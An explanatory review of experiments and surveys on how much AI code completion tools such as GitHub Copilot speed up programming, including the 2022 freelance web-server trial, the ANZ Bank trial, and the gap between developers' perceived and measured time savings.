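# Perceived and measured productivity gains from AI code completion in controlled programming tasks

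## What code completion tools do and how their effect is measured

AI code completion tools suggest code in a programmer's editor while the programmer types. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, released a trial version of the best-known tool, GitHub Copilot, to a limited number of users in June 2021. GitHub promised faster work, and researchers soon began to test that claim. Some ran controlled experiments, in which volunteers worked on set programming tasks with or without the tool while the researchers recorded how much they finished and how long it took. Others surveyed programmers about how much the tool had helped. Several later studies did both with the same people, whose answers did not always match the measured times. To compare such results, readers need to know what the tool did, which outcome the researchers measured, and in what unit participants gave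 their own estimates.

### How a completion tool works

Code completion software in the editor picks moments when a suggestion might be useful, for example when the cursor is not in the middle of a word. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub, 2022) describes what the early Copilot did next. The editor plug-in sent a prompt, a piece of text drawn from the code in the editor, to a language model on a remote server, and the model predicted how that text would continue. A set of rules dropped the request if the programmer had moved on in the meantime, and determined how much of the model's answer to display.

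A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. But programmers rarely write a file from top to bottom, so a good suggestion has to fit the code both above and below the cursor. Developers train completion models to do this with a method called fill-in-the-middle, which *From Completion to Editing* (2026) traces to work by Bavarian and colleagues in 2022. In *Mellum* (2025), Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues describe how they used this method to train the completion model that the editor maker JetBrains built for its own products. They cut a file into a beginning, a middle and an end, moved the middle to the last position, and trained the model to predict it from the other two parts. At first they made the cuts at random. In a later round of training they removed meaningful units, such as the body of a function or a loop, because that is closer to what people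 write in one go.

The need for speed limits which models a completion tool can use. JetBrains wanted its tool to answer 90% of requests within half a second, and chose a fairly small model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). General chat models are poorly suited to code completion. Pavlichenko and colleagues criticize their cost, delay and poor handling of code below the cursor. GitHub's *The road to better completions* similarly reports that chat models tend to repeat the code before the cursor or overwrite the code after it.

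The suggestion appears as grey text. The programmer can press Tab to accept it, press Escape to dismiss it, or ignore it and keep typing. Programmers accept a minority of suggestions. According to de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, JetBrains editors displayed 31% of the suggestions they requested from the model, and users accepted 31% of those displayed, or roughly one in ten of those requested. Ziegler and colleagues found that Copilot's acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept, was 27% in early 2022.

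Every displayed suggestion takes a moment to read, and accepted code may still need checking and repair. The tool saves time overall only if the typing and thinking it replaces would have taken longer than this extra work. In earlier observations summarised by De Moor and colleagues, programmers who already knew what they wanted used completion to get there faster, while others used it to explore possible approaches. Novices sometimes drifted, going in circles as they debugged suggested code that did not do what they intended.

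### Chat assistants and coding agents

GitHub (2021) launched Copilot as a completion tool that suggested "whole lines or entire functions". It ran on Codex, an OpenAI model with a large share of public source code in its training data. OpenAI has since reused the name Codex for a coding agent. A chat assistant instead writes or explains code in reply to a typed request. GitHub (2023) made Copilot Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, generally available at the end of December 2023. In February 2025 GitHub introduced an agent mode for Copilot. Coding agents edit files and run commands over many steps with little human input. Copilot's agent mode could find and fix errors in its own code and continue until it had finished the task, but it asked the user to approve terminal commands.

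Many developers now use agents daily at work. *AI Coding Agents* (JetBrains Research, 2026) reports that 90% of the more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July 2026 used agents at work at least weekly, and 68% daily. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 37% of its respondents used agents daily at work in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. In *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (JetBrains Research, 2026), developers attributed about 47% of their recent code to agents, 38% to writing it themselves with some AI help, and 27% to writing it by hand. The shares total more than 100% because respondents chose ranges and the analysts averaged the midpoints.

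Completion has also changed. By October 2025, Copilot's suggestions came from a version of GPT-4.1 (GitHub, *GPT-4.1 Copilot code completion model*, 2025). Ordinary completion only continues the code at the cursor, but GitHub has added "next edit suggestions", which predict the programmer's next change from the code already written.

A result from 2022 therefore describes the tool as it was in 2022. The freelance developers who finished a small web server 55.8% faster with Copilot had suggestions from Codex and no agent. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, at the first attempt, while current models solve 95% or more. The programmer's job differs too. A programmer using completion writes the program and judges a few lines at a time, whereas one using an agent describes a task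 and later reviews a finished set of changes. Because time goes to different activities, the old percentage cannot simply be scaled up for a better model. The mistake is easy to make because different versions share the name Copilot, and *Vibe Coding* itself appears to credit the 55% figure to the later, GPT-4 version.

### Completion rate, task completeness and completion time

Experiments on set tasks report up to three outcomes. The completion rate is the share of participants who fully finish a task. Task completeness is how much of the task one participant finishes, scored from 0 to 100. Researchers might base this score on the share of required features that work. Completion time is how long a participant takes to finish the task.

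These measures can give conflicting results within a single experiment. Suppose ten people attempt the same task, five without a tool and five with it, and the researchers stop everyone after 60 minutes. Suppose also that each person works at a steady pace. The numbers below are invented.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes each person would need | 30, 40, 50, 80, 100 | 24, 36, 45, 57, 58 |
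| Completion rate at 60 minutes | 60% | 100% |
| Mean task completeness at 60 minutes | 87 | 100 |
| Mean completion time, finishers only | 40 min | 44 min |
| Mean time, unfinished attempts counted as 60 minutes | 48 min | 44 min |
| Mean completion time with no time limit | 60 min | 44 min |

With the tool, the completion rate rises by 40 percentage points, but task completeness rises by only 13, because the two people who ran out of time without it had already done 75% and 60% of the work. The average time among finishers makes the tool look harmful, at 44 minutes with it and 40 without, even though the group with the tool is faster at every rank from quickest to slowest. This happens because the average excludes the two slowest people without the tool, who didn't finish, but includes the two slowest with it, who finished just before the deadline.

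Counting the unfinished attempts as 60 minutes still shows a benefit, but puts it at 8% when the true figure is 27%. Survival analysis, a family of statistical methods for incomplete durations, handles these attempts better by recording each one as "at least 60 minutes". The problem is greater for hard tasks, because more people leave them unfinished, and it matters most for beginners.

All three outcomes also depend on a fixed assignment. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, argue in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that counts of code lines or submitted changes can rise without more work getting done. For instance, AI-written code may be wordier, or programmers may split one change into several.

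### Time saving, output per hour and the perception gap

The time saving is the reduction in completion time as a share of the time needed without AI:

*time saving = (time without AI − time with AI) ÷ time without AI*

A task that takes 60 minutes by hand and 45 with the tool has a time saving of 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. If AI slows the work, the time saving is negative. Some papers use the opposite sign. Becker and colleagues divide the expected time with AI by the expected time without it and subtract one, so −50% means the task takes half the time. They measured a 19% slowdown among experienced open-source developers, which is a time saving of −19%.

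The perception gap compares this measurement with what participants believe:

*perception gap = perceived time saving − measured time saving*

Someone who thinks the tool saved 40% of their time when it saved 25% has a perception gap of 15 percentage points. Subtracting the two numbers makes sense only if they cover the same tasks and use the same unit, and answers to questions about "productivity" are often not in the same unit as the measured result.

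A programmer who needs 50% less time per task can finish two tasks in the time that one used to take, so output per hour rises by 100%. In general, a time saving of *s*, written as a fraction, raises output per hour by *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). A 20% time saving gives 25% more output, and a 75% time saving gives 300% more. Conversely, an output gain of *p* corresponds to a time saving of *p* ÷ (1 + *p*), so 50% more output per hour means about 33% less time per task. The two percentages are nearly equal for small effects, but the difference grows with the size of the effect.

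*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a survey of 57 people at a technology company about various AI coding assistants. Twenty-six reported a productivity increase of at least 50%. This means a time saving of at least 33% if they meant output per hour, or at least 50% if they meant time saved. The difference in units alone could produce a 17-percentage-point gap between perceived and measured time savings.

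Outside controlled tasks, productivity gains are harder to measure because AI also changes what people choose to work on. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, half of them regular users of the coding agent Claude Code. The median respondent said that AI made tasks three times as fast, a time saving of 67%. Median estimates of how much more value their work produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR had expected such a difference because AI leads people to take on work that would otherwise not be worth the effort, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a researcher could have inspected without one. Assigning a specific task removes this ambiguity, but the results apply only to that task.

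### Experimental designs and confidence intervals

In a between-subjects design, each person works either with the tool or without it. Researchers assign people at random so that skill and motivation even out between the groups on average. If participants chose for themselves, keen or experienced programmers might pick the tool and make it look better than it is. Random assignment does not guarantee balance in any one experiment, however. Programmers differ widely in speed, so in a small study a few fast people in one group can create a difference that the tool did not cause.

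A crossover design reduces that problem. Each person works once with the tool and once without it, on different tasks and in varied order. Researchers can then compare each person's two sessions, so they need fewer participants. The tasks must be about equally hard, or each must appear equally often in both conditions. Practice and fatigue also carry over from one session to the next. Varying the order spreads these effects across the conditions, but a student who learns a technique from the tool's suggestions will still know it in a later session without the tool.

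Researchers can also randomise tasks. In the METR trial, 16 developers listed real jobs from their own projects, and a simulated coin flip determined whether AI was allowed for each of 246 tasks. Researchers must also define which tools are allowed in the condition without AI. In that condition, Becker and colleagues banned completion by language models but permitted search engines, so they compared AI-assisted work with ordinary web-assisted programming.

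A confidence interval shows how much chance may have affected an estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range of effect sizes compatible with the data, calculated so that if researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. If a study measured a time saving of 30% with an interval from −5% to 55%, the best guess would be a substantial saving, but a small slowdown would also fit the data. With an interval from 20% to 40%, the same 30% would be fairly firm evidence that the tool helped. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many participants, which is why small studies often fail to establish even the direction of an effect.

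### Forecasts, estimates and rating scales

Participants can judge AI's effect before or after the work, and Becker and colleagues collected both kinds of judgment. Before developers knew which condition they would get, they forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. At the end of the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their completion times. A forecast records expectations, while a later estimate can draw on experience. The later estimate still requires a guess, because nobody sees how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Both are in units of time, so researchers can use either to calculate a perception gap, provided they say which one they used.

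Survey results depend a good deal on the exact question. In METR's survey, one item asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver equally valuable work, and another asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. METR intended one answer to be roughly the reciprocal of the other, but the responses differed meaningfully. METR (2026) is still optimistic about questionnaires with carefully chosen questions.

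Agreement scales are easier to answer but harder to interpret. Ziegler and colleagues asked Copilot users to rate the statement "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An average of 4 would show that people tend to agree, but not whether they have in mind a gain of 5% or 50%. Researchers therefore cannot subtract a measured time saving from the score, and can only check whether people who agree more strongly also gain more.

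The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures perceived workload. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, usually straight after a task. The performance rating comes closest to perceived productivity, but participants rate how successful they felt without comparing the task to one done without the tool. Lower effort or frustration can be a benefit of code completion even when the task takes just as long.

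## The 2022 GitHub Copilot trial with 95 freelance developers

The best-known measurement of code completion's effect on productivity comes from an experiment that ran from 15 May to 20 June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Those with Copilot, which then offered only code completion, took 55.8% less time on average than those without it.

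Michels and colleagues found that this was the most repeated productivity figure in the literature they reviewed, although it came from a single short exercise. The researchers who ran the trial also asked participants how much Copilot had helped or would have helped them, so the trial is an early test of whether programmers can judge the gain.

### Recruitment, task and timing

The researchers advertised on Upwork, a freelancing website. Their posting mentioned Copilot, asked for experienced JavaScript engineers, and described a routine task to complete with or without AI help. They sent 166 offers, and 95 people accepted. After these people signed a contract, the researchers randomly assigned 45 to work with Copilot and 50 without it. Nobody could therefore turn down the job because of their group, though they could still drop out later.

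Most of the participants described in the paper were aged 25 to 34 and came from India or Pakistan. They had six years of coding experience on average and reported coding for nine hours a day. Their median income was between $10,000 and $19,000 a year. The Copilot group watched a one-minute introductory video and received installation instructions. Both groups could search the web and use Stack Overflow as they normally would.

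Participants had to write a "toy" web server that did not use a network. The program took the text of a web request and returned the text of a response. The response had to contain either the requested file and its length or the right error code, such as 404 for a missing file or 405 for an unsupported type of request. The researchers supplied a skeleton program and twelve automatic tests, which participants could read but not change. Everyone therefore knew exactly what a correct solution had to do, which is unusual in ordinary software work.

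GitHub Classroom, a platform for setting and grading coding assignments, recorded how long each participant took. Timing started when a participant joined the assignment and received a personal copy of the code, and stopped at the first submission that passed all twelve tests. Participants could submit as often as they liked. This method leaves little room for judgement, but the recorded times include any breaks, such as meals or phone calls.

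Pay fell as time passed:

| Time to finish | Pay |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 minutes | $160 |
| 31–60 minutes | $120 |
| 61–90 minutes | $80 |
| 91–120 minutes | $50 |
| 121–150 minutes | $30 |
| More than 150 minutes | $20 |

Participants who did not finish were paid less. The posting listed an expected maximum of about an hour, but those who finished without Copilot took 161 minutes on average. At least some of that group had therefore worked past the point where hurrying could earn them more.

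### Completion rate and completion time

Thirty-five people in each group finished the task, which was 78% of the 45 with Copilot and 70% of the 50 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −11 to +25 percentage points, so the trial cannot establish whether Copilot helped more people finish. GitHub's *Research* (2022), which announced the results that September, gave the two percentages without this interval and described the Copilot group's rate as higher. The researchers could also see how many tests each unfinished program passed, a rough measure of completeness, but the paper does not report those counts.

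Among those who finished, the average completion time was 71.17 minutes with Copilot and 160.89 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8%. The p-value was 0.0017, meaning that if Copilot made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in fewer than two of every thousand such experiments.

The trial is good evidence that Copilot sped up this task for people who finished it, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The confidence interval for the time saving runs from 21% to 89%. At the lower end, Copilot would raise output per hour by about 27%, and at the upper end by about 800%.

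### Participants' own estimates

After the task, the researchers asked the Copilot group how much the tool had helped. They showed the other group a one-minute demonstration of Copilot and asked how much it would have helped. Both groups answered 35% on average.

Peng and colleagues compare this 35% with the measured 55.8% and conclude that participants underestimated the gain. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) and Lobentanzer's *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) repeat that conclusion. But the two percentages may not be in the same unit, because Peng and colleagues describe the 35% as an increase in productivity, whereas the 55.8% is a reduction in time. The table shows both figures in each unit.

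| | Time saving | Gain in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 55.8% | 126% |
| Estimated, if 35% meant productivity | 26% | 35% |
| Estimated, if 35% meant time saved | 35% | 54% |

If participants meant productivity, the perception gap is about −30 percentage points, compared with −21 in the paper. The true gap would be slightly larger, because converting each person's answer to a time saving and then averaging gives a lower figure than converting the average. For example, if half of a group reported no gain and half reported 70%, the average productivity gain would be 35%, but the average time saving would be about 21%.

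The paper does not reproduce the question that participants answered about their productivity, and its two descriptions leave the question's meaning unclear. According to the study design section, participants estimated "how much faster" they had completed the task, which could refer to a change in either time or rate. According to the results section, they estimated a productivity gain or loss as a percentage. Becker and colleagues note that they use "speedup" in a similarly loose way, for a percentage change in time, although the word strictly refers to a rate.

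The underestimate is also uncertain, because both 26% and 35% fall inside the 21–89% confidence interval for the measured time saving. The participants may have been about right on average, and the trial may have overstated the benefit by chance. The 35 people in each group who completed the task and survey also exclude anyone who failed to finish with Copilot, and those people might have rated it lower.

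### Why users and non-users gave the same answer

The Copilot group had used the tool for about an hour, while the other group had seen only a short demonstration. There is no sign that the users' average estimate was closer to the measured figure than the other group's, as it should have been if using Copilot had taught people how much time it saved.

One explanation is that Copilot users had to imagine doing the task without it, while the others had to imagine having it. Both groups had also watched a short video about Copilot and knew that the study concerned a productivity tool. They may have both expected a moderate benefit, and an hour's work on one task may have been too little to change that expectation.

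Copilot users and participants who did the task without it gave the same average estimate of the gain, 35%, so the users' average was no more informative about the size of the gain than the other group's guesses. A survey of users alone could not have revealed this, because their 35% would have looked like a report of experience. The equal averages do not prove that users learned nothing from the experience, since individual answers varied and, with so few participants, a modest difference between the groups could easily go unnoticed.

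Participants who had used Copilot seemed to value it more. The researchers asked for the highest monthly price at which participants would still want to hear about Copilot's release. The average was $27.25 among those who had used it and $16.91 among those who had not, a statistically significant difference. Peng and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that the tool helped. It could also mean that Copilot made the work more enjoyable or less tiring, which would raise the price participants named without changing their estimate of the time saved.

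In METR's trial, experienced developers made the opposite error and overestimated the benefit of AI. Lobentanzer attributes the contrast to task complexity, arguing that AI tools can exceed expectations on a small, well-defined task but have drawbacks in a large, familiar project that developers fail to anticipate. This is plausible, but the trials also differed in their tools, participants and survey questions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of complexity.

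### Which developers gained most

The paper's abstract suggests that Copilot could help people move into software careers. This suggestion is based on an analysis of how the time saved varied with eight characteristics, including experience, age and income.

Nobody did the task both with and without Copilot, so no individual's time saving is known. The researchers used a standard workaround, which for two groups of equal size amounts to doubling each person's completion time and making the times without Copilot negative. A Copilot user who took 70 minutes counts as +140, and someone who took 160 minutes without it counts as −320. The average of the two is −90, or 70 minus 160. A regression on these numbers estimates how the effect changes with each characteristic. The method is valid, but the individual values vary so widely that the estimates are imprecise, especially with only about 70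 people.

Each additional year of programming experience was associated with about 8 minutes less time saved with Copilot. This result is the main support for the paper's suggestion that Copilot could help people move into software development careers, but it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 significance threshold (p = 0.063). Each additional hour of daily coding was associated with about 12 minutes more time saved (p = 0.017). People aged 25 to 44 saved about 75 minutes more than other participants (p = 0.030). The paper describes this as a larger benefit for older programmers, but most participants were under 35, so the result provides little evidence about people late in their careers. Time saved did not clearly differ by employment, income, education or preferred programming language.

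Testing eight characteristics also raises the risk of chance findings. If Copilot helped everyone equally and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about a third of the time. The finding on experience has some later support. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), a study of Copilot at three companies, also found larger gains among less experienced developers. Peng and Demirer, two of the trial's four researchers, worked on both studies.

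### Problems with the time result

The average times cover only people who finished, and Copilot may have changed who did. A rough calculation limits how much this could matter, assuming that Copilot never stopped anyone from finishing. At the other group's completion rate, about 31.5 of the 45 Copilot users would have finished anyway, and the remaining 3.5 finished only because of the tool. Even if those 3.5 people took no time at all, the least favourable assumption for Copilot, the others would have averaged 79 minutes, still 51% less than the group without Copilot. The calculation ignores chance variation, and it fails if Copilot led some people to give up, perhaps after they had followed bad suggestions for too long. The paper does not explain why 25 of the 95 participants did not finish.

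Four participants, all without Copilot, took more than 300 minutes. Peng and colleagues report that their results remain robust without these four, but give no revised figure. The published averages imply that the other 31 finishers in that group took at most 143 minutes on average, which would reduce the time saving to 50% or less. This is still a large effect, and excluding the four may understate Copilot's benefit if it helps people get stuck less often. The recorded times include breaks, so they can't by themselves show whether someone was stuck or taking a break.

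A third problem probably makes the measured benefit of Copilot too small. Five people in the Copilot group did not complete the sign-up and started without the tool. The researchers apparently still counted them as Copilot users, since the group size is 45. This is sound because it preserves the random assignment, but it measures the effect of being offered Copilot, which is probably smaller than the effect of using it. If all five finished and took as long as the average person without Copilot, the other 30 who finished averaged about 56 minutes, 65% less than the average without Copilot.

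Becker and colleagues object that the task, writing a basic web server, is unrepresentative of most software development and probably resembles much of the material that language models learn from. Readers raised the same point within days of GitHub's announcement, in comments under Kokotajlo (2022), in *Linkpost*. Erich Grunewald expected the result to be an upper bound, because the task was common, JavaScript was popular, and most programmers spend their days changing existing code. Julian Bradshaw had found Copilot most useful for extending existing code, since it could draw on the surrounding file, and said that it went wrong when starting from scratch.

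The developers without Copilot could look up similar examples on the web, which should have reduced any unfair advantage, but finding and adapting an example takes longer than accepting a suggestion. Because the trial used only one task, it cannot show how much of the benefit came from that task being a familiar one. Peng and colleagues caution that the gain may vary across tasks and programming languages. They also did not study code quality, so a program that passed all twelve tests counted as finished even if it was hard to maintain.

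Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. Automatic timing and testing made it harder for their expectations to influence the measurements, but the company's researchers still chose the task and the analysis. Kokotajlo, who also cited publication bias and the easy task, advised against taking the result very seriously until there was much more independent research.

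*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) rated the trial as having a high risk of bias. It gave the same rating to all seven laboratory studies of productivity in the analysis.

### Later measurements of the same kind of tool

Cui and colleagues tested the 2022–2023 version of Copilot, which was still a completion tool, in randomised experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) per week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

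The original 55.8% time saving is equivalent to a 126% gain in output per hour, so this study's 26% gain is only about a fifth as large. Michels and colleagues say it is roughly half, which compares the 26% directly with the 55% time saving. Part of the difference would exist even if Copilot worked equally well in both studies, because employees also spend time in meetings, planning and reviewing other people's code, so even a large saving in coding time produces a smaller increase in weekly output.

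Maier and colleagues found a similar contrast across studies of several AI coding tools, including Copilot and the Cursor editor. They expressed each effect in standard deviations so that different outcomes could be compared. The average benefit was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Demirer returned to the question with two other economists in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The study was observational, so unmeasured differences between the groups could have affected the results. Code completion was associated with 228% more lines of code, but only 36% more commits (saved sets of changes) and 10% more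 software releases. The researchers attribute the smaller increases in commits and releases to later steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. The 2022 trial stopped timing developers before any of those steps.

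## Experiments with easy, medium and hard tasks

The web server trial used a single task, so it could not show whether Copilot's benefit changes as tasks get harder. Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, gave participants easy, medium and hard tasks and found no significant gain in speed or success with Copilot, although most participants preferred to work with it. A year later, engineers at ANZ, an Australian bank, reported solving problems in 42% less time with Copilot. The two studies defined difficulty differently, and both had very few results for hard tasks.

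### Copilot against ordinary autocomplete

Vaithilingam and her colleagues recruited 24 people through mailing lists at two universities. All but one were students, and all but one had programmed for at least two years. Each person did one Python task with Copilot, which then offered only code completion, and a different one with IntelliSense, the standard autocomplete in the Visual Studio Code editor. IntelliSense only lists possible next words or symbols. Participants could search the web in both conditions and had 20 minutes per task.

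The easy task was to delete the first and last columns of a data file. The medium task was to collect all the links on a web page. The hard task was to draw a scatter plot with a given size, date format and title. The researchers varied the order of tasks and tools, and eight people attempted each task with each tool. Since nobody did the same task twice, the comparison between tools on each task is between different people.

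The last two columns below are calculated from the individual times in the paper, with unfinished attempts and the few that ran past the limit counted as 20 minutes.

| Task | Finished, autocomplete | Finished, Copilot | Published mean time, autocomplete | Published mean time, Copilot | Mean with 20-minute cap, autocomplete | Mean with 20-minute cap, Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7:01 | 6:11 | 7:01 | 6:10 |
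| Medium | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 11:44 | 11:56 | 11:44 | 13:57 |
| Hard | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 13:36 | 11:06 | 15:40 | 14:26 |
| All | 22 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 10:23 | 9:18 | 11:28 | 11:31 |

The published averages cover only people who finished, and they are about a minute (10%) shorter with Copilot. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.53), and neither was the difference in failures, five with Copilot and two without. Counting unfinished attempts as 20 minutes eliminates the one-minute advantage. The published average for the hard task without Copilot also omits one recorded time of 23:13. Including it would raise that average to 15:12 and make Copilot look better on the hard task.

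With eight people in each group, one extra failure changes the completion rate by 12.5 percentage points, so the results are weak evidence about any single level of difficulty. The screen recordings help to explain the failures. Three of the five people who failed with Copilot had accepted incorrect code. They noticed the errors but underestimated the work needed to fix them, and ended up in what the researchers call a "debugging rabbit hole". One of them was trying to extract links with a regular expression, a text-search pattern that is very hard to get right for web pages. A library that reads the page's structure would have been better, but because Copilot had suggested the pattern, the participant kept trying to fix it until time ran out. The other failures, two with each tool, came mainly from inexperience with Python libraries.

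### Why most participants preferred Copilot

After both tasks, 19 of the 24 participants said they preferred Copilot to IntelliSense, and 23 said it was more helpful, but only ten felt more confident about its code. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the helpfulness of Copilot's code at 6.16 on average, against 4.45 for IntelliSense. These ratings cannot be used to calculate the gap between perceived and measured productivity gains, but they show that people can strongly prefer a tool without working measurably faster.

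Participants liked having something to start from instead of an empty file, even when the suggestion was wrong. Copilot also spared them some web searches and wrote almost the whole solution for four of them. Seven said it could save time.

Participants complained most about working with code they had not written. Twelve found Copilot's code hard to understand and change, and five felt they had less control over their program. One said debugging was harder because they had no initial intuition about where the errors might be. Another threw away a whole function and started again because they did not understand parts of it. Eight trusted Copilot only for simple tasks.

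Vaithilingam and colleagues suggest that the time lost this way cancelled out the time saved by generating code. Copilot produced code faster than a web search, but online examples usually worked and came with explanations and discussion. Their explanation fits the recordings, although the experiment did not separately measure time spent searching, reading and debugging.

### The ANZ Bank trial

*The Impact of AI Tool on Engineering at ANZ Bank* (Chatterjee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-week trial in June and July 2023, before GitHub made Copilot Chat generally available. After two weeks of preparation, the engineers spent two weeks using Copilot on work they chose themselves. In the final two weeks, they solved six set Python problems a week. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups, one with Copilot and one without, and swapped the groups after the first week.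 Everyone received the same problems in the same week, and people without Copilot could still search the web.

After each problem, engineers reported in a survey how many minutes they had spent, and the researchers did not time them. The researchers had wanted at least 60 participants, who could have supplied 720 reports, but they received only 200 reports. They removed six duplicates and 22 reports from people who could not solve the problem, leaving 172.

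The average reported time was 30.98 minutes without Copilot and 17.86 with it, a saving of 42%. The median fell from 20 minutes to 10. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.001), though the test's sample size was only 22. As in the 2022 study, the average excludes failures. The paper does not give the number of unsolved problems in each condition, so readers cannot tell whether the exclusion raised or lowered the measured saving.

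Participants rated the difficulty of the tasks themselves, according to *The impact of AI tooling on engineering at ANZ Bank*, DX's newsletter summary of the trial.

| Rated difficulty | Reports without Copilot | Reports with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 11 | 11 |
| Easy | 52 | 59 |
| Medium | 15 | 14 |
| Hard | 4 | 6 |

Engineers with Copilot reported spending less time on average at every difficulty level. The paper plots these averages without printing the figures, and describes the improvement as largest for hard problems. That claim is based on ten reports and leaves out unsolved attempts, which were the most likely to have been hard. It is also unclear whether the improvement was largest in minutes or as a percentage. A 40% reduction is 4 minutes on a ten-minute problem and 24 minutes on an hour-long one, so hard problems can show the largest reduction in minutes even if Copilot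 reduces time by the same percentage at every level.

The paper's results by skill are ambiguous in the same way. When the researchers combined the skill levels into three groups, beginners had the largest percentage saving, 52%, compared with 40% for the most advanced group. The advanced group saved more minutes, about 16 against 10, because it reported longer times to begin with. The text describes Copilot as most helpful for expert Python programmers, and DX repeats this.

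Because engineers rated difficulty after the work, Copilot may also have affected the ratings. A problem that feels hard without Copilot may feel easy with it, so the two "hard" categories may contain different problems. The ratings show no sign of this on a large scale, since engineers rated 77% of problems easy or very easy without Copilot and 78% with it, but rating the problems in advance would have been safer.

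Copilot users' code passed 12.86% more of the automatic tests, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Engineers' opinions were positive but moderate. The median answers were that they spent "a bit less time" debugging with Copilot and would have needed "a bit more time" to write the same code without it. These mild answers and the 42% saving could both be accurate, because the answers come from the first two weeks, when engineers were using Copilot for their own work, and the 42% comes from short set problems in the last two weeks.

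### Why the two trials differ

The results conflict less than they seem to. A rough calculation from the individual times in the 2022 study gives a 95% confidence interval of about −24% to 45% for the time saving among people who finished. ANZ's 42% lies just inside that range. The 2022 study was too small to rule out a large benefit, so it does not show that Copilot had no effect.

Real differences between the trials may also have mattered. ANZ's engineers had used Copilot for two weeks before the timed problems, whereas the participants in 2022 had a quick tutorial. Copilot had also had another year of development by the time of ANZ's trial. ANZ chose short algorithm exercises because its engineers had to fit them around their jobs, while the tasks in 2022 depended on knowing the right library. People who report their own times and know which condition they are in may also skew them in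 favour of a tool they like. Chatterjee and colleagues think enthusiasts were more likely to volunteer. After the bank extended Copilot beyond these early users, it began to see uneven benefits across teams, according to iTnews' *ANZ examines uneven benefits from AI-augmented coding*.

A small study of people writing Python can still find an effect. Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues (2024) also tested 24 programmers on Python tasks, comparing Copilot's code completion, a chat assistant based on GPT-3, and a web browser alone. The study found that AI assistance significantly increased its measures of productivity. The studies differ in too many ways to show which factor explains the contrast in results.

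### What makes a task difficult

A task may be hard because it has many steps, the programmer does not know the language or library, the new code must fit into a large existing program, or the model cannot solve the problem. An AI tool may help with some of these difficulties but not others.

Di and Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding*, graded tasks by the length of a correct solution, from about 16 lines to 51. They gave 12 people 20 minutes per task. With Copilot's code completion, participants solved four of four easy tasks, three of four medium ones and one of four hard ones. The success rate fell as tasks grew longer, but the study had no group without AI, so the benefit at each level is unknown. Splitting a task up may help. In the 2022 study, three of the people who finished the hard task did so by writing a separate code comment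 as a prompt for each part.

When programmers use an unfamiliar library, completion can supply commands they would otherwise have to look up, but they are also less able to notice mistakes.

In a 2026 experiment, Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers who were learning a new library to work with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with AI did not finish significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later test without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that the lower scores were associated with delegating the work to the AI, although participants chose how to use it.

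Changing an existing program is a different kind of task, because the programmer has to find the right place for the change and avoid breaking other parts. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), students added to existing code with and without Copilot's completion and chat. With Copilot, they took 34.9% less time on the only task that everyone finished, about 14 minutes instead of 21, and passed an average of 6.3 automatic tests instead of 4.2. But the experienced developers in the METR trial were slower with AI on large projects that they already knew well. The effect of AI may depend less on the size of a codebase than on how much the programmer knows that isn't available to the tool.

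*ChatGPT* (2026), a small study of developers changing unfamiliar code with or without ChatGPT, suggests that AI can partly replace understanding of the code. Among people with a medium understanding of the system, two of three succeeded with ChatGPT and none of three without it. Six people are too few to establish an effect, but the result illustrates how someone can finish a task without fully understanding the program.

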